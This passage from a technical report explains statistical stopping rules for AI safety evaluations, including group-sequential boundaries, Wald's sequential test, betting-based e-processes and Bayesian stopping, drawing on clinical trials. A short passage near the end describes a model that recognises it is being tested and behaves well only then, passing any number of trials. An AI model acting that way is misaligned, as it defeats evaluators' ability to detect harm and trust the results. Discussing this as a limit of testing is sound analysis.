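| 54 | 36–18 | 37–17 | 40–14 | 40–14 |
| 72 | 47–25 | 46–26 | 50–22 | 51–21 |
| 90 | 57–33 | 55–35 | 55–35 | 55–35 |

At 18 events, a 14–4 split gives z = 2.36, just short of the Pocock boundary of 2.41, and a 15–3 split crosses it with z = 2.83. The most extreme split possible, 18–0, gives z = 4.24, which is below the O'Brien–Fleming boundary of 4.56. Under that rule, the trial would continue even if all 18 injured users had been in the same group.

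The O'Brien–Fleming column amounts to stopping when one group has at least 20 more events than the other. Multiplying each boundary by the square root of the number of events gives a difference of 19.4 at every look, which rounds up to 20 because the total is even and so the difference must be too. This boundary is a horizontal line on a plot of the random walk described earlier. Pocock's boundary rises from a difference of 12 events at the first look to 24 at the last.

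Under Haybittle–Peto, the required difference falls sharply at the end, so the company can declare that a safeguard works even when the latest results count against it. Suppose the split is 49–23 after 72 events, which is not enough to stop. The next 18 events split 6–12, with twice as many harms in the safeguard group as in the other. The final split is 55–35, which is enough to declare that the safeguard works. The University of Washington slides call this a "reversal of fortune" and describe O'Brien–Fleming as the steepest falling boundary that avoids it.

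### Why the calculation must be exact

The normal approximation treats z as continuous, but 18 events can split in only 19 ways. There are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 equally likely sequences of 18 fair coin tosses. In 172 of them, at least 16 tosses land on the first group, so the exact two-sided p-value for a 16–2 split is 2 × 172 ÷ 262,144 = 0.0013. The normal approximation gives 0.00097, so a trial that relied on it would stop at 16–2 even though the exact p-value is above the 0.001 threshold. A 17–1 split does meet the threshold, with an exact p-value of 2 × 19 ÷ 262,144 = 0.00014.

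The approximation can also make the p-value too large. For an 18–0 split, it gives 0.000022, while the exact value is 0.0000076. Both are above the O'Brien–Fleming boundary of about 0.0000051, so the trial continues.

Because there are so few possible splits, the trial also can't use exactly the error rate that the boundary allows. Pocock's boundary allows a false-positive probability of 0.016 at the first look. A 14–4 split has an exact p-value of 0.031, which is too high, and a 15–3 split has one of 0.0075. The company therefore has to set its stopping threshold at 15–3, which uses less than half of the allowed probability.

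These discrepancies change the trial's overall false-positive rate. Repeating the step-by-step calculation with exact binomial probabilities gives 4.2% for the Pocock splits, 4.5% for the exact Haybittle–Peto splits and 5.4% for the O'Brien–Fleming splits. The company could lower the O'Brien–Fleming rate to 4.0% by requiring a 56–34 split at the final look, but no final split would make it exactly 5%.

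These errors are modest because the trial expects 90 events. They become serious when the evaluator relies on one or two looks with fewer events, or when the boundary is far in the tail, where a small absolute error in a probability is a large relative error.

### Spending the error rate

The standard tables assume equally spaced looks, which are rare in real trials. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which compared the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients, planned seven looks with O'Brien–Fleming boundaries. At the sixth look, the statistic was 2.82, above the boundary of 2.23, and the trial ended almost a year early. But its monitoring board had met on calendar dates, and the number of deaths between meetings varied. DeMets and Lan write that critics also asked what would have happened if the board had wanted an additional meeting.

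Lan and DeMets developed the alpha-spending function, which sets how much of the false-positive rate the trial may use by each information fraction t. The evaluator chooses this function in advance. It rises from zero at t = 0 to the full rate at t = 1. At each look, software calculates the boundary that keeps the total used so far within the permitted amount.

A two-sided 5% test allows 2.5% in each direction. For one direction, the two usual functions are

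O'Brien–Fleming type: α(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(2.24 ÷ √t)]

Pocock type: α(t) = 0.025 × ln[1 + (e − 1)t].

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and 2.24 is the value that such a variable exceeds 1.25% of the time. Both functions approximate the older boundaries when the looks are equally spaced.

| Events so far, out of 90 | Pocock type, total spent | O'Brien–Fleming type, total spent |
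|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.74% | 0.00005% |
| 36 | 1.31% | 0.04% |
| 54 | 1.77% | 0.38% |
| 72 | 2.16% | 1.22% |
| 90 | 2.50% | 2.50% |

Suppose the company chooses the O'Brien–Fleming type, but a public holiday delays the first meeting until 25 events have occurred. The information fraction is 25/90, or 28%, and the function permits a total false-positive probability of 0.002%. If the safeguard has no effect, the probability of a split in its favor at least as extreme as 23–2 is 0.001%, and at least as extreme as 22–3 is 0.008%. The trial can therefore stop for benefit at 23–2, even though no look at 25 events was planned.

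Spending functions also work well with exact probabilities. A boundary can only move by whole events, so it can leave part of the allowance unused, and that part carries over to later looks. With the Pocock type, stopping at 15–3 uses 0.38 of the permitted 0.74 percentage points. At 36 events, the permitted total is 1.31%. The company can set the boundary at 26–10, which brings the total to 0.84%, but not at 25–11, which would bring it to 1.65%.

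An evaluator could abuse this flexibility by adding looks when the results come close to the boundary. DeMets and Lan report that, with the two usual functions, the false-positive rate changes very little even if the evaluator more than doubles the frequency of looks in response to a strong trend. In the worst case other researchers constructed, deliberate abuse of a spending function could double the rate.

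### Counting events, not users

A spending function depends on an accurate information fraction, which measures how far the evaluation has progressed. When harms are rare, precision depends on the number of events, so progress must be measured in events. DeMets and Lan do this for survival trials by dividing the number of deaths so far by the number expected at the end. *Assessing the impact of efficacy stopping rules on the error rates*, a simulation study of trials with several treatment arms, uses the same definition.

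Online experiments often count participants instead. *An automated platform trial framework for A/B testing* estimates the information fraction as the number of participants enrolled divided by the planned maximum. This estimate is reasonable if each participant supplies about the same amount of evidence soon after enrolling, but it fails when harms are rare and reports arrive late.

If the company has enrolled 600,000 of its planned 1.2 million users but reviewers have confirmed only 27 events because many reports have not yet arrived, the trial is 50% complete by users but 30% complete by events. The O'Brien–Fleming function permits a cumulative false-positive probability of 0.15% at 50% and 0.004% at 30%, so a company that counted users would allow itself about 36 times the correct probability. It would also assume that this look has a correlation of 0.71 with the final one, when the true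 value is 0.55. Less correlated looks make a false positive more likely overall, so the later boundaries would also be too low. The University of Washington slides give an extreme case in which the two looks come after 10 and 10,000 observations. Testing at the 5% level each time then produces a false positive 9.75% of the time, almost as often as two separate experiments would.

### One group and a known rate

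A staged rollout usually has no randomised comparison group, but the company may know how often the harm occurred before the new version. If so, it can set a boundary on the number of events in a single group. Trials of risky treatments commonly have such rules for severe side effects, known as toxicities.

Martens, Lian and Logan (2025), in *TITE-Safety*, write a general version of this boundary. Let p₀ be the highest tolerable rate, n the number of patients evaluated so far and N the planned maximum. The trial stops when the number of events reaches

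n × p₀ + c × √[p₀(1 − p₀)] × n^Δ × N^(0.5 − Δ).

The first term is the number of events expected at the tolerable rate. The rest is a safety margin, with c chosen to give the desired false-positive rate. The margin grows with the square root of n when Δ is 0.5, as in Pocock's design, and stays constant when Δ is 0, as in O'Brien and Fleming's. Values of Δ between 0 and 0.5 give boundaries between these two.

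Older rules count a patient only after the full observation period, which may be 100 days. The new TITE ("time to event") method also counts patients who are still under observation. Someone who has gone 30 of the 100 days without a toxicity counts as 0.3 of a patient, while someone who has already had a toxicity counts as a whole patient. The rule compares the number of toxicities with the sum of these weights. The weights assume that toxicities are equally likely at any time during the period.

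In simulations with a tolerable rate of 10%, true rates of 25% or more and 50 patients, Martens and colleagues found 5–8% fewer toxicities with TITE-Safety than with the older rules when the observation period was 30 days, and 15–22% fewer when it was 100 days. The chance of detecting the excess risk was about the same. The paper's abstract gives the reduction as "20% or more", which matches only the upper end of these results. The Pocock version brought no reduction. An earlier method from the same research group, in *Sequential monitoring of time-to-event safety endpoints in clinical trials*, reduced expected toxicities by up to 20%, but it assumes more about when events occur. When most toxicities came early in the observation period, its false-positive rate sometimes exceeded 10%, compared with 5–7% for TITE-Safety and an intended rate of 5%.

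The researchers also redesigned the stopping rules of a real trial of bone marrow transplants for 30 children with sickle cell disease. They expected up to 15% of patients to develop a severe immune reaction. One candidate rule would stop the trial at 4 reactions among fewer than 7 effective patients, or at 10 among 30. Five of the 29 children who received transplants had the reaction, and none of the candidate rules would have stopped the trial.

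Their free software package, stoppingrule, calculates boundaries for single groups. Martens and Lian (2025) document it in *Create and Evaluate Stopping Rules for Safety Monitoring*. The user enters the tolerable rate, the maximum number of patients, the false-positive rate and the type of rule. For binary outcomes or event times, the package also estimates how often the rule would stop a trial at various true rates and how many people would be harmed first.

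A chatbot developer could use partial follow-up in the same way, since severe harms may take weeks to surface. But the simulations used tolerable rates of 10% and 25%, at least a thousand times the rate in the safeguard trial, so they don't show how large the gain would be for rare harms. The normal approximation also becomes much worse at low counts. If the known rate is 10 in 100,000, a rollout to 20,000 users should produce two events. If it produces six, the normal approximation gives a one-sided p-value of 0.002, but the exact Poisson value is 0.017, seven times as high. The normal curve is symmetrical, so it underestimates the chance of counts far above the average when the average is close to zero and counts cannot fall below it.

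The known rate may be uncertain. If it comes from 20 events among 200,000 earlier users, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 15 in 100,000. A boundary based on 10 in 100,000 could lead evaluators to stop a harmless rollout or miss a real increase. Using a separate rule for each of several harms also increases the overall chance of a false alarm. Martens and colleagues knew of no published method for monitoring several safety outcomes jointly.

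### Choosing how strict to be early

The next table compares the boundaries in the safeguard trial. The figures come from exact binomial calculations that use the splits given earlier and the exact version of Haybittle–Peto. The last three rows assume that the safeguard halves the harm.

| | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall false-positive rate | 4.2% | 5.4% | 4.5% |
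| Chance of stopping at 18 events | 10% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Average number of events when the trial ends | 59 | 67 | 81 |
| Power | 82% | 90% | 89% |

Pocock's boundary ends the trial about eight events sooner on average than O'Brien–Fleming's. Giving everyone the safeguard would have prevented one event in three, so the earlier stop prevents two or three severe harms within the trial, and possibly more among users outside it. But Pocock's boundary also increases the chance of missing a safeguard that works from 10% to 18%. The company could bring that chance back to 10% by raising the maximum to about 109 events, or 1.45 million users.

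*Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials*, which reanalyzes a trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, shows a similar increase in the number of events needed. With two interim looks, the O'Brien–Fleming design required 393 events and the Pocock design required 503.

Early results can mislead for reasons besides the small number of events. DeMets and Lan point out that the first patients in a trial may not resemble later ones and that randomisation may not yet have balanced the groups. In a chatbot trial, the first confirmed harms may be those that were easiest to find. Results extreme enough to stop a trial early also tend to exaggerate the effect, as discussed in a later section.

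However, strictness can be excessive when the harm is severe. Under O'Brien–Fleming, the safeguard trial would continue even if all of the first 18 harms occurred among users *with* the safeguard, which few people would consider acceptable. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial faced a less extreme version of this problem when drugs meant to prevent dangerous heart rhythms proved harmful. According to DeMets and Lan, the trial stopped with less than 10% of the expected events. Its spending function resembled O'Brien–Fleming but was less strict at the start, which let the monitoring board act on early evidence.

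A lenient early boundary can also speed up the adoption of a useful treatment. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a Brazilian trial of surgical clot removal after a stroke. At the first look, after 174 of 690 planned patients had completed follow-up, the p-value was 0.004, below the boundary of 0.0125, so the trial stopped. An O'Brien–Fleming spending function would have required a p-value below about 0.00001 at that point. The estimated benefit barely changed when the researchers added the patients who had enrolled in the meantime (the odds ratio went from 2.24 to 2.28).

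The rule that stops a trial most readily at early looks does not always protect people best. In the single-group simulations by Martens and colleagues, which checked for excess toxicity after each patient, the Pocock rule had the lowest power and was one of the two rules with the most toxicities. It used up at least half of its permitted false-positive rate on the first 10% of patients, so it needed strong evidence to stop the trial after that. The rules with the fewest toxicities stopped less readily at the start than Pocock but more readily than O'Brien–Fleming.

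For the safeguard trial, O'Brien–Fleming is a sensible boundary for declaring a benefit, because adopting a useless safeguard based on 18 events would be hard to reverse. It is a poor choice for detecting harm. The company can set a separate, more lenient boundary for harm and add a pause rule so that people review a run of harms in the safeguard group before the first planned look. Ciolino and colleagues advise monitoring boards to treat boundaries as guidelines and to weigh them with everything else they know about the trial.

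### Use in AI evaluation

Searches of a preprint archive and a medical database found no published AI safety evaluation that used group-sequential boundaries to decide when to stop. Companies may use them internally without publishing the results. The breast screening trial MASAI had an interim safety analysis, but its limit was a fixed cancer detection rate, not a group-sequential boundary.

The closest published example, *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, tests capability. It applied a Pocock spending function to benchmark scores of models that process images and text. The researchers compared 1,000 pairs of strong models, adding examples in batches of 100. They found a reliable difference in 76% of pairs, against 55% with a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. They did not correct for multiple comparisons. Their method also assumes independent observations and an approximately normal statistic,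 which are easier to defend for hundreds of benchmark scores than for 18 harms.

*Suitability Filter* (2025), a method for checking whether a classifier still performs well after deployment, recommends Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries for repeated tests, but its formulas for them are not the standard ones. For five looks, its O'Brien–Fleming formula sets the p-value threshold at 1% for the first look, about 2,000 times the standard value, and at 5% for the last. Testing at 5% on the last look uses the entire permitted false-positive rate, so any earlier chance to stop pushes the total above 5%. Its Pocock formula, which divides 5% by the number of looks, is too strict. With five looks, it sets each threshold at 1% instead of 1.6%, which keeps the total false-positive rate below 5% but makes a real effect harder to detect. Established software such as gsDesign, which the benchmark study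 used, calculates the standard boundaries, but these still need an exact check when there are very few events.

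## Monitoring after every observation

A group-sequential design allows a few planned looks at the data, but an evaluator who automates the prompting could check the results after every response. Wald designed the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) for this kind of checking, and most later methods build on it.

### Wald's test

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model produces a certain harmful output. A rate of 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable, and a rate of 1 in 2,000 is acceptable. The developer tolerates a 5% chance of failing a model with the acceptable rate (α) and a 5% chance of passing one with the unacceptable rate (β). Each trial consists of one prompt and one response. After every trial, the developer calculates the likelihood ratio

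L = (probability of the results so far at 1 in 1,000) ÷ (their probability at 1 in 2,000).

L starts at 1. A harmful output multiplies it by 0.001 ÷ 0.0005 = 2, and a clean response multiplies it by 0.999 ÷ 0.9995, or about 0.9995. The model fails if L reaches an upper threshold and passes if L falls to a lower one. Until then, testing continues. Wald's thresholds are

upper: (1 − β) ÷ α = 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19

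lower: β ÷ (1 − α) = 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 1/19.

These thresholds limit the chance of each error. Any series of results that ends with L at 19 or more is at least 19 times as probable for an unacceptable model as for an acceptable one. Adding the probabilities of all such series shows that an unacceptable model is at least 19 times as likely to fail as an acceptable one. An unacceptable model's probability of failing can't exceed 1, so an acceptable model's is at most 1/19. The same reasoning at the lower threshold limits the chance that an unacceptable model passes.

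The 5% figures are approximate because L can jump past a threshold. Each clean response lowers L so little that a passing model ends almost exactly at 1/19, and the chance of passing an unacceptable model is just above 5%. A harmful output doubles L, so a failed model can end anywhere between 19 and 38. The chance of failing an acceptable model is therefore between 2.5% and 5%.

| Harmful outputs so far | Model passes at trial | Model fails if the latest harmful output came by trial |
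|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,885 | cannot fail |
| 1 | 7,271 | cannot fail |
| 2 | 8,657 | cannot fail |
| 4 | 11,430 | cannot fail |
| 5 | 12,816 | 1,046 |
| 6 | 14,202 | 2,433 |

The test ends after about 5,900 trials if none produces a harmful output. Kaur's formula for clean benchmarks gives the same number when the result must reduce the odds by a factor of 19. Each harmful output adds about 1,390 trials, because it doubles L and it takes that many clean trials to halve L again.

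An acceptable model will usually produce some harmful outputs, so the test doesn't end at the first one. A model with a harmful output rate of 1 in 2,000 produces about three in 5,885 trials on average, and has only a 5% chance of producing none. A developer who rejected every model at its first harmful output would reject about 19 in 20 acceptable models with this rate before they could pass. Even four harmful outputs in a row raise L only to 16.

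The answer changes if the developer wants to know whether the model can produce the output at all. Kaur points out that a reproduced harmful output then multiplies the odds that it can by 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the test procedure reports one falsely, so an ε of 1% gives a factor of 100. A single set of working instructions for a nerve agent could justify a pause, although it barely helps to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000.

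### How many trials it saves

With the same two error rates, a test of fixed size needs about 31,400 trials and passes the model if at most 22 responses are harmful. By Wald's formula, which ignores how far the test statistic overshoots the thresholds, the SPRT needs about 17,300 trials on average if the model has the acceptable rate and 13,700 if it has the unacceptable one. If the true rate is between the two, at about 1 in 1,390, the average is roughly 25,000, and some runs will last more than 60,000 trials. Because runs can be this long, evaluators usually set a maximum number of trials, which slightly changes the error rates.

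In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (listed at ICML 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply the SPRT to claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The evaluator chooses a safety threshold p₀, runs n independent trials and uses the number of successes in a one-sided test of whether the true success rate is below p₀. The paper derives exact tests for a fixed n and a sequential version that needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. That is close to the 45% saving for an acceptable model in the example above.

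The saving is relative to a fixed test that allows some harmful outputs. A developer willing to fail the model at the first harmful output needs only 2,995 trials, by the rule of three, but that test would fail 78% of models with a harmful-output rate of 1 in 2,000.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The evaluators had run too few trials to rule out those capabilities at the relevant rates, but this doesn't mean that the models had them.

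Testing for several capabilities makes the problem worse, because each test is another chance to declare a dangerous model safe. The simpler of the paper's two corrections, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities and a total error of 5%, each test is allowed an error of 0.5%, which raises the number of clean trials needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2,995 to 5,296.

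### Watching for any increase

Wald's test requires the evaluator to name the unacceptable rate. A developer watching a rollout may not have one in mind, because any increase in harm matters. If the developer tests for a doubling and the new version raises the rate tenfold, the likelihood ratio will grow more slowly than it would in a test for a tenfold increase.

Vaccine safety researchers face the same problem. They may know how often a condition normally occurs, but not how much a vaccine might raise its rate. In 2011, Martin Kulldorff and colleagues published a maximised SPRT for this purpose. At each look, it uses whichever increased rate best fits the data. If c events have occurred and μ were expected, the ratio is

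(c/μ)ᶜ × e^(μ − c) when c is greater than μ, and 1 otherwise.

Wald's threshold isn't valid for this ratio, because choosing the best-fitting rate after seeing the data makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The evaluator instead sets a maximum length of surveillance and calculates the threshold numerically. Surveillance ends if it reaches that maximum without an alarm.

Suppose the known harm rate is 10 in 100,000 and the developer plans to watch the first 100,000 users, expecting 10 events. For a 5% false-positive rate, the alarm threshold for the likelihood ratio is about 32. After 20,000 users, the developer expects two events. If six have occurred, the ratio is 3⁶ × e⁻⁴ = 13, so surveillance continues, although a single test at that point would give a p-value of 0.017. A seventh event would raise the ratio to 43 and trigger an alarm.

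The test can also raise an alarm too early. In this example, one event among the first 116 users would trigger an alarm, even if it happened by chance. Later versions avoid this by requiring a minimum number of events before an alarm.

### Betting against a hypothesis

Anytime-valid methods keep their error guarantee however often the evaluator checks the results and whenever testing stops. A bet shows how this works. A gambler doubts that a model's harm rate is as high as 1 in 1,000. She starts with $1 and, before each trial, bets that the response will be clean. If the harm rate were 1 in 1,000, fair odds would give her a $1 profit on a clean response for every $999 staked.

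If the rate really is 1 in 1,000 or higher, she can't make money on average, however she varies her stakes or chooses when to quit. Her chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, because otherwise she could quit at $20 and end with more than $1 on average. So an evaluator who rejects the high rate when her wealth reaches $20 has at most a 5% chance of rejecting it wrongly.

Statisticians call her running wealth an e-process. *CELEUS* (2026), which describes a method for evaluating language models, defines it formally. An e-process starts at 1 and never falls below zero. If the hypothesis under test is true, the expected value of the process is at most 1 under every stopping rule. The evaluator rejects the hypothesis when the process reaches 1/α.

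If the gambler stakes half her money on every trial, a clean response multiplies her wealth by 1.0005 and a harmful output halves it. Her wealth is then the reciprocal of Wald's ratio. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses Wald's ratio as the simplest of several e-processes. The size of the stake determines how quickly a clean run becomes convincing and how much she loses on a harmful output.

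| Betting strategy | Clean trials to reach $20 | Trials to reach $20 with one harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| Stake everything each time | 2,995 | never |
| Stake half each time | 5,987 | 7,374 |
| Start with 50 cents in each strategy | 3,530 | 8,759 |

Staking everything is equivalent to the zero-failure test behind the rule of three. It needs the same 2,995 trials, so checking after every response requires no extra trials if the model never produces a harmful output. But one harmful output bankrupts the gambler. Dividing the dollar between the two strategies gives a fairly quick result if the model produces no harmful outputs, and leaves some money to recover with if it does.

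The same idea gives an interval for the harm rate. A separate gambler bets against each possible rate, and the interval contains every rate whose gambler has never reached $20. The intervals computed after each trial form a confidence sequence, which means there is at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval guarantees coverage only at a sample size chosen in advance, and that its coverage may fail if the evaluator decides when to stop by looking at the data.

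### Why some valid intervals are useless for rare harms

Anytime-valid intervals differ enormously in width. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, uses one to decide whether a model answers a given question reliably enough. The system generates answers repeatedly until it can certify that the error rate is within a set limit or above it, and it declines to answer if it can't certify that the rate is within the limit. After n answers, the upper limit on the error rate is the observed rate plus

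√[ln(2 × log₂(2n) ÷ δ) ÷ (2n)],

where δ is the permitted chance of error. This is a Hoeffding-type bound, named after the statistician Wassily Hoeffding.

With δ at 5% and n at 3.4 million, the logarithm is about 6.8. Dividing it by 6.8 million and taking the square root gives a margin of 0.001. The evaluator would therefore need about 3.4 million error-free answers to show that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. With a fixed sample size, about 3,000 error-free answers are enough.

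Most of this difference would remain without continuous monitoring. A one-sided Hoeffding bound would need 1.5 million trials even for a single look. Its margin depends only on n, so it has to be wide enough for an error rate of 50%, where the variance of each result is 0.25. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the variance is about 0.001, or 250 times smaller. The formula as printed is far too wide for rare errors, although it is slightly too narrow to hold at every sample size when errors and correct answers are equally common.

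Exact binomial intervals do much better at low rates. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the Clopper–Pearson interval, the standard exact method for a fixed sample, to repeated responses to one prompt. With no harmful outputs, its upper limit is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), which falls to 1 in 1,000 after 3,688 trials when α is 5%. A one-sided limit needs only 2,995 trials because none of the 5% error is allocated to a lower limit.

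Likelihood ratios and bets have a similar advantage for continuous monitoring, because they use the actual probability of a rare event instead of a worst-case variance. Hsu and Shekhar, citing earlier work, report that confidence sequences based on betting improve on Hoeffding-type ones in theory and in experiments.

Nazeri and colleagues also found a way to calculate a lower bound on the probability of harm that avoids the stopping problem. A language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment it might produce next, so an evaluator with access to these probabilities can calculate the exact probability of any response to a prompt. The researchers search for harmful responses and add up the probabilities of those they find. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm for that prompt, and it has no sampling error, so the evaluator can stop the search at any time without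 a correction. However, a low total doesn't show that the model is safe, because the search may have missed harmful responses.

### Results on language models

Most of the published reductions in sample size come from measuring ordinary performance. *CELEUS*, for example, estimates a model's average score on a fixed pool of questions. It grades the most informative questions and fills in the rest with predictions from other models. A betting method keeps the interval valid. *CELEUS* reached the target precision with 54–62% fewer graded answers than the comparison methods.

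Much of that advantage would disappear for rare harms. To generalise from the pool to all possible questions, *CELEUS* adds a Hoeffding margin that depends on the pool's size. If this step uses half of a 5% error probability, a margin of 0.001 requires a pool of about 2.2 million questions, even if the evaluator grades only a small share of them.

Hsu and Shekhar used older models' results to predict which questions would be most informative about a new one, but picking questions at random worked better on some of their synthetic datasets. If a method gives some questions a very small chance of selection, the gambler has to bet cautiously, so her evidence grows more slowly.

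Zhou and colleagues looked for groups of cases on which an AI system performs badly. They tested a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. Their auditor, a program that chose each case based on earlier results, searched for groups with accuracy below 83%. In their experiments, which also included simulated failures, some tests reached a conclusion after about 20 cases.

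That speed depends on failures being common. Betting on an accuracy of 58% against a hypothesis of 83% takes about 17 cases on average to reach $20, while betting on a harm rate of 2 in 1,000 against a hypothesis of 1 in 1,000 takes about 7,700. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for some prompts, harmful outputs appear only after 10,000 or more samples. Its method is to steer the model toward unsafe responses and use rare-event statistics to estimate how often they would occur normally.

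Zhou and colleagues also found that their less capable auditors often passed models that had a real weakness. The statistics were correct, because the models had passed those audits. But passing an audit shows that a model is sound in general only if the auditor would have found any serious weakness.

### The price of stopping at any time

The safeguard trial shows the disadvantage of continuous monitoring. If the safeguard does nothing, each event is equally likely to occur in either group. A gambler who expects the safeguard to halve the harm bets a third of her money, at even odds, that the next event will occur in the group without it. Her wealth grows by a third if she is right and falls by a third if she is wrong. The trial stops for benefit when she has turned $1 into $40, which limits the chance of a false finding of benefit to 2.5%, the same as a two-sided 5% test allows in each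 direction.

At the five looks planned earlier, after 18, 36, 54, 72 and 90 events, the gambler needs splits of 16–2, 27–9, 37–17, 48–24 and 58–32. Each is one event stricter than Pocock's boundary, but the company can also stop between looks, as early as a 13–0 split. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary allows stopping at 55–35 after 90 events, when she has only about $5.

If the company capped the trial at 90 events, its power would be a little under 80%, compared with 90% for O'Brien–Fleming. By a normal approximation, restoring 90% power would take a maximum of nearly 130 events, or about 1.7 million users instead of 1.2 million. With no maximum, a trial of a safeguard that works would stop after about 68 events on average, almost the same as under O'Brien–Fleming. The trials that run longer would therefore mainly be those with unlucky early results and those of useless safeguards, which would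 usually never stop.

The betting test has two advantages when events are few. It doesn't rely on a normal approximation, so its guarantee is as good after 13 events as after 90. The company can also extend the trial beyond 90 events if the result is still unclear, whereas a group-sequential trial has used its whole false-positive allowance by then. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* notes that some sequential methods need neither the normal approximation nor the preset number of looks that its own Pocock design requires.

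Planned looks are the better choice for the safeguard trial, where a monitoring board might meet every month or two. They need fewer users for the same power, and an exact calculation can correct the boundaries. Continuous methods suit automated testing, where another thousand responses may cost little and no meeting is needed to review them.

### Assumptions that both approaches need

Neither approach corrects for prompts that repeat one another. Suppose the prompts in Wald's test come in families of ten, and the model responds in the same way to every prompt in a family. The 5,885 clean trials then contain only about 589 independent observations, and a model that produces harmful outputs for 1 family in 1,000 would pass about 55% of the time instead of 5%. The gambler's guarantee also fails, because after one clean response the other nine in the family are certain to be clean, yet she still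 wins bets on them at odds meant for independent trials.

The model must also stay the same throughout the evaluation. If a developer updates it after 4,000 clean trials and carries the ratio over, the new version needs only 1,885 more clean trials to pass. A new version with the unacceptable rate would pass at least 15% of the time. Restarting the ratio at 1 after each update avoids this problem. *CELEUS* also assumes that the model does not change during the evaluation.

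Zhou and colleagues' changepoint version divides the gambler's initial money among bets that begin at different times, so a long run of good results does not hide a weakness that appears later. A developer could use the same method to detect a harmful update, but not to certify that the new version is safe. Changing the automated judge raises a similar problem because, as Kaur notes, the scoring rule defines which outputs count as harmful.

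The test prompts must also represent the intended use, or the evaluator must correct for the difference. Suppose half of the test prompts concern self-harm, compared with 1% of real conversations, and the model produces harmful outputs for 1 in 500 self-harm prompts and for no others. The rate is 1 in 1,000 in the test but 1 in 50,000 in use. In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, Hait (2026) shows how to weight each result by its group's share of real use divided by its share of the test, while keeping the interval valid at all times. A separate guarantee for every group requires many more trials. In Hait's simplified case of equally important groups, ten groups need at least about ten times as many trials as a single overall result.

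A model that recognises a test can defeat both approaches. Kaur argues that if a model adopts one strategy whenever it infers that it is being evaluated, no number of tests can reveal more than that strategy reveals. A model that behaves well only during tests could pass after 5,885 clean trials, and running another 100,000 would not expose it.

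## Bayesian stopping and the dispute over whether the rule matters

A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible harm rate, and updates it to a posterior as results arrive. The evaluator can stop when the posterior gives a high enough probability that the system is harmful, or when its credible interval is narrow enough. Many Bayesians say they may look at the data as often as they like without adjusting the posterior. If they are right, the corrections for repeated looks described so far are unnecessary.

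### Stopping when harm is probable

*Safety and impact of eculizumab withdrawal* (Dunn, Brocklebank and colleagues, 2022) describes a British trial that used a posterior probability to decide when to stop for harm. Patients with atypical haemolytic uraemic syndrome, a rare and life-threatening disease, usually take the drug eculizumab for life, although it greatly raises their risk of meningococcal infection. The trial would take up to 30 patients off the drug and count severe events over two years. The researchers put the rate of these events at 6% under standard care and expected 12% after withdrawal.

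After every five patients, the investigators would calculate the posterior probability that the higher of the two rates was the true one. The trial would stop for harm if this probability rose above 80%, or because withdrawal looked safer than treatment if it fell below 5%. The 80% limit meant stopping at 2 events among 5 patients, 3 among 10 or 15, 4 among 20, or 5 among 25 or 30. Simulations showed how often the trial would stop for harm.

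| True rate of severe events | Chance of stopping for harm |
|---|---|
| 6% | 10% |
| 12% | 44% |
| 18% | 75% |
| 24% | 93% |

If withdrawal doubled the rate, the trial would probably run to the end without stopping. The 80% limit is how strongly the researchers must believe in the harm before they act, not how likely they are to detect it. The trial could not have reached the 5% limit. In a simple comparison of 6% with 12%, starting from even odds, 30 patients without an event lower the probability of the higher rate only to about 12%.

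For this reason, designers of Bayesian trials usually simulate a stopping rule before adopting it. Hagar, Golchi and Klein (2025) note in *Group Sequential Design with Posterior and Posterior Predictive Probabilities* that designers often choose the probability limits and sample sizes to control the same error rates as a conventional trial. The limits can also apply to a posterior predictive probability, which is the probability that the trial will succeed at its final analysis, given the results so far.

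### How optstop decides

AISI's optstop, released in August 2026, checks the precision of its estimates at two levels. For a single item, such as one maths problem, it stops repeating the prompt once the interval for that item is narrow. For a grouping, usually one model on one task, it skips the remaining runs once the interval for the average success rate is narrow. A hierarchical model treats the items' success rates as draws from a common distribution, so the estimate for an item with few runs also uses data from the other items.

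The tool's main stopping criterion is the width of the 97% credible interval. In the validation tests, the tool stopped when the width fell below 0.05, or 2.5 percentage points either side of the midpoint. Under the fallback, a stabilisation criterion, it fits a line to the most recent widths and stops when the slope is close to zero and isn't becoming steeper. This ends runs that would need an impractical amount of data to reach the target width.

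Both criteria become stricter when the estimated success rate is below 1%. The tool multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so a target of 0.05 requires an actual width of 0.01. It also divides the permitted slope by five. Because this adjustment applies only to low success rates, it depends on which outcome the evaluator scores as 1. A model that rarely produces harmful outputs gets the extra runs if a harmful output scores 1, but not if a safe response does, because its success rate is then near 100%.

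*Knowing When to Stop* reports tests in nine settings, each with about 2,000 planned runs. The settings combined three types of score with three levels of performance. The table shows the share of these runs that the tool would have saved.

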